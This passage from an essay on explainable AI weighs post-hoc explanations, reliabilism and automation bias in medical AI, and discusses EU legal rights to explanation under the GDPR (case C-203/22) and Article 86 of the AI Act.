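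This argument is convincing about mechanisms but less so about counterfactuals, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model stays accurate when experimenters edit one of the genes, its predictions show what would happen after such edits, whatever its internal steps. But accurate predictions about ordinary patients do not establish that the model would stay accurate after an edit, just as a barometer's accurate storm predictions do not show that moving its needle would prevent a storm.

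Oh and Jin still accept post-hoc outputs as a source of hypotheses. But because a feature the model uses may be an accident of the training data, they say it is worth investigating only if it fits existing theory or evidence, or if scientists can test it.

### "Ersatz understanding" in medicine

A doctor usually has to decide whether to act on a model's advice about a patient, not look for hypotheses. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations are poor grounds for this decision. They are mainly concerned with surrogates, and argue that a doctor who reads a surrogate's reasons falsely believes she understands the model better. This is the charge of "ersatz understanding" that Fleisher tried to answer.

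They also object that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that when a model makes a mistake, an inaccurate account of its reasons can hinder the investigation. They add that regulators who allowed only models that a simpler algorithm can approximate well might exclude some of the most accurate ones.

Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask for more clinical trials that test how a device performs when its intended users operate it, at least when the risks are high. They compare medical AI with drugs, which many doctors prescribe without knowing how the trials were designed, because they trust the regulator and other experts. But for decisions about who gets scarce treatment, such as dialysis, they favour a readable model even if it is less accurate, since fairness may require clear rules in advance.

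They count counterfactual explanations among the post-hoc methods they criticize, yet they recommend letting users ask for a model's output with altered inputs, which is how people find and check such explanations. Their argument is therefore much stronger against simplified stand-ins for a model than against answers that come from running the model itself.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts often cannot report how they reached a judgment either, and that doctors confidently rely on them anyway. This shows that people can reasonably trust advice without a faithful explanation, but not that an unfaithful explanation is a reason for trust. A doctor relies on a colleague largely because of the colleague's training and past results.

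An unfaithful explanation can also help people judge whether a decision is justified. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which is what actually moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which justifies the action. They argue that post-hoc methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most. If a chart lists sneezing and headache as reasons for a flu diagnosis, a doctor can check whether these symptoms support the diagnosis, even if the model used something else. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct does more for trust and for people's ability to contest decisions than openness about how an algorithm works.

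Knowing that the symptoms support a model's diagnosis may be enough for that one case, but it gives no assurance about the next. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, when his real worry is that it would change his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but if an employee finds the money, the manager will still reject it. Similarly, a doctor who knows only that the symptoms support this diagnosis cannot tell how the model will behave when the symptoms change.

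### Trusting the record instead

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, challenges the widespread view that there is an important black-box problem. She treats interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief and freedom from discrimination, which people can often pursue directly. For example, a bank can compare its model's decisions about men and women with similar finances without explaining any individual decision.

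Disagreements between a doctor and a model are harder to settle by the model's track record. If the model is right more often than she is, its record is a reason to defer to it in general, but she cannot tell from the record whether her current patient is one of the exceptions.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma base trust in medical AI on reliability. Under their computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the process. According to Oh, Durán's later work groups the evidence of reliability under three headings: how well engineers designed, built and maintained the system; how it uses scientific theories and expert assessment; and how scientific communities came to accept it.

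In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss the common worry that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust. The worry is reasonable because, as Páez pointed out, the decision to act on a diagnosis also depends on goals and aversion to risk, but a heat map would not settle that decision either.

### When a good record misleads

A more serious objection is that a record of accuracy covers only cases like those in the tests. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" was 94.0% accurate on posts held back from training. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on 1,638 web pages, half about atheism and half about Christianity, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing. After they removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, the classifier scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone who went by the first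 test would have chosen the version that did worse on the web pages, whereas most of the people who saw LIME's explanations chose the one that did better.

A defender of reliabilism can answer that the web pages also exposed the problem, and more directly. But someone has to suspect a problem before collecting new pages, and an explanation can prompt that suspicion. In the experiment with the classifier that recognised wolves by snow, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw explanations of ten predictions. The number who trusted the classifier then fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

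Researchers have since used more elaborate methods on medical models. Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes how researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford audited melanoma classifiers. They combined generative AI with human expertise to identify which medically relevant factors contribute to the classifiers' predictions and where the classifiers go wrong.

Explanations do not expose every fault, however. Hatherley and colleagues cite research which found that they may fail to reveal a model's reliance on accidental cues. An output that exposes a fault is therefore much stronger evidence than one that looks normal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of models rely on an accidental cue. Explanations raise an alarm about half of these models, and about 5% of the sound ones. The chance that a model is faulty is then

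$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 71\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 12\%$$

after an alarm and after no alarm respectively. An alarm turns a minor worry into a probable fault, which engineers can confirm by altering the cue. The absence of an alarm only lowers the risk from 20% to 12%, and by less if the method often misses such cues.

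### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

A doctor benefits from an explanation only if it helps her tell good advice from bad. In the insulin experiment, explanations made people follow the system more often even when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite similar results, including research in which explanations failed to reduce, and in some cases worsened, automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking carefully. In other research, people with explanations performed worse than people who had only the model's output.

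But Hatherley and colleagues also report an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who saw its saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its outputs. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule incorrect ones. Hatherley and colleagues mention other research in which explanations reduced overreliance. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that explanations make people either gullible or careful.

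A gain in overall accuracy does not by itself show that explanations help people judge advice. Suppose only two diagnoses are possible, so a doctor who rejects the model's answer picks the other one. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses at a hospital where the model is right for 80% of patients and at a new one where it is right for only 40%.

| How often the doctor accepts the model's answer | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
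|---|---|---|
| 80%, whether it is right or wrong | 68% | 44% |
| 95%, whether it is right or wrong | 77% | 41% |
| 85% when it is right, 50% when it is wrong | 78% | 64% |

If an explanation merely persuades the doctor, moving her from the top row to the middle one, her accuracy at the first hospital rises by nine points. A trial there could hardly distinguish persuasion from real discernment, which gives 78%. At the second hospital, discernment makes her much more accurate, while persuasion makes her slightly less accurate. Senoner and colleagues' result is valuable because they looked at correct and incorrect predictions separately. The clinical trials that Babic and colleagues recommend would need to do the same.

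### What European law requires

Someone turned down by a model may want an explanation to help them challenge the decision rather than trust it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too poor.

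The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

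An attribution could easily fall short of this. Suppose a bank requires both a high income and a clean record, and so refuses an applicant who has a high income but a past default. If the baseline is someone with neither advantage, the model outputs 0 for both the baseline and the applicant, so both of her Shapley values are 0 and a chart of them would be blank. If the baseline is someone with both advantages, the model's output falls from 1 to 0, and the values are 0 for income and −1 for the default. She could learn what she needs to know from this second chart and a sentence explaining the baseline.

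Even then, most of the explanation would come from the sentence. The counterfactual "You would have got the loan without the default" is simpler and closely matches the Court's suggestion. If the model used more features, a score might combine several effects, and she could not work out from it how a change in her data would alter the result. A surrogate's rule is not what the bank "actually applied", though it might be acceptable if the bank showed that it matched the model in cases like hers. A counterfactual could also be inadequate if the bank chose it to conceal a more important reason, such as her race.

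Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right, which also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a model's output. A person can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Most models that read medical scans are not covered, because they count as high-risk under the rules for medical devices instead. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

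The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, and the duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

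An attribution might identify some of the main elements of a decision, if the bank states the baseline and has checked the scores against the model. It cannot describe the system's role in the decision, because that depends on what the bank's staff did with the output. The applicant would also need to know whether an employee reviewed her case, what else the employee considered, and whether the employee could have overruled the model.
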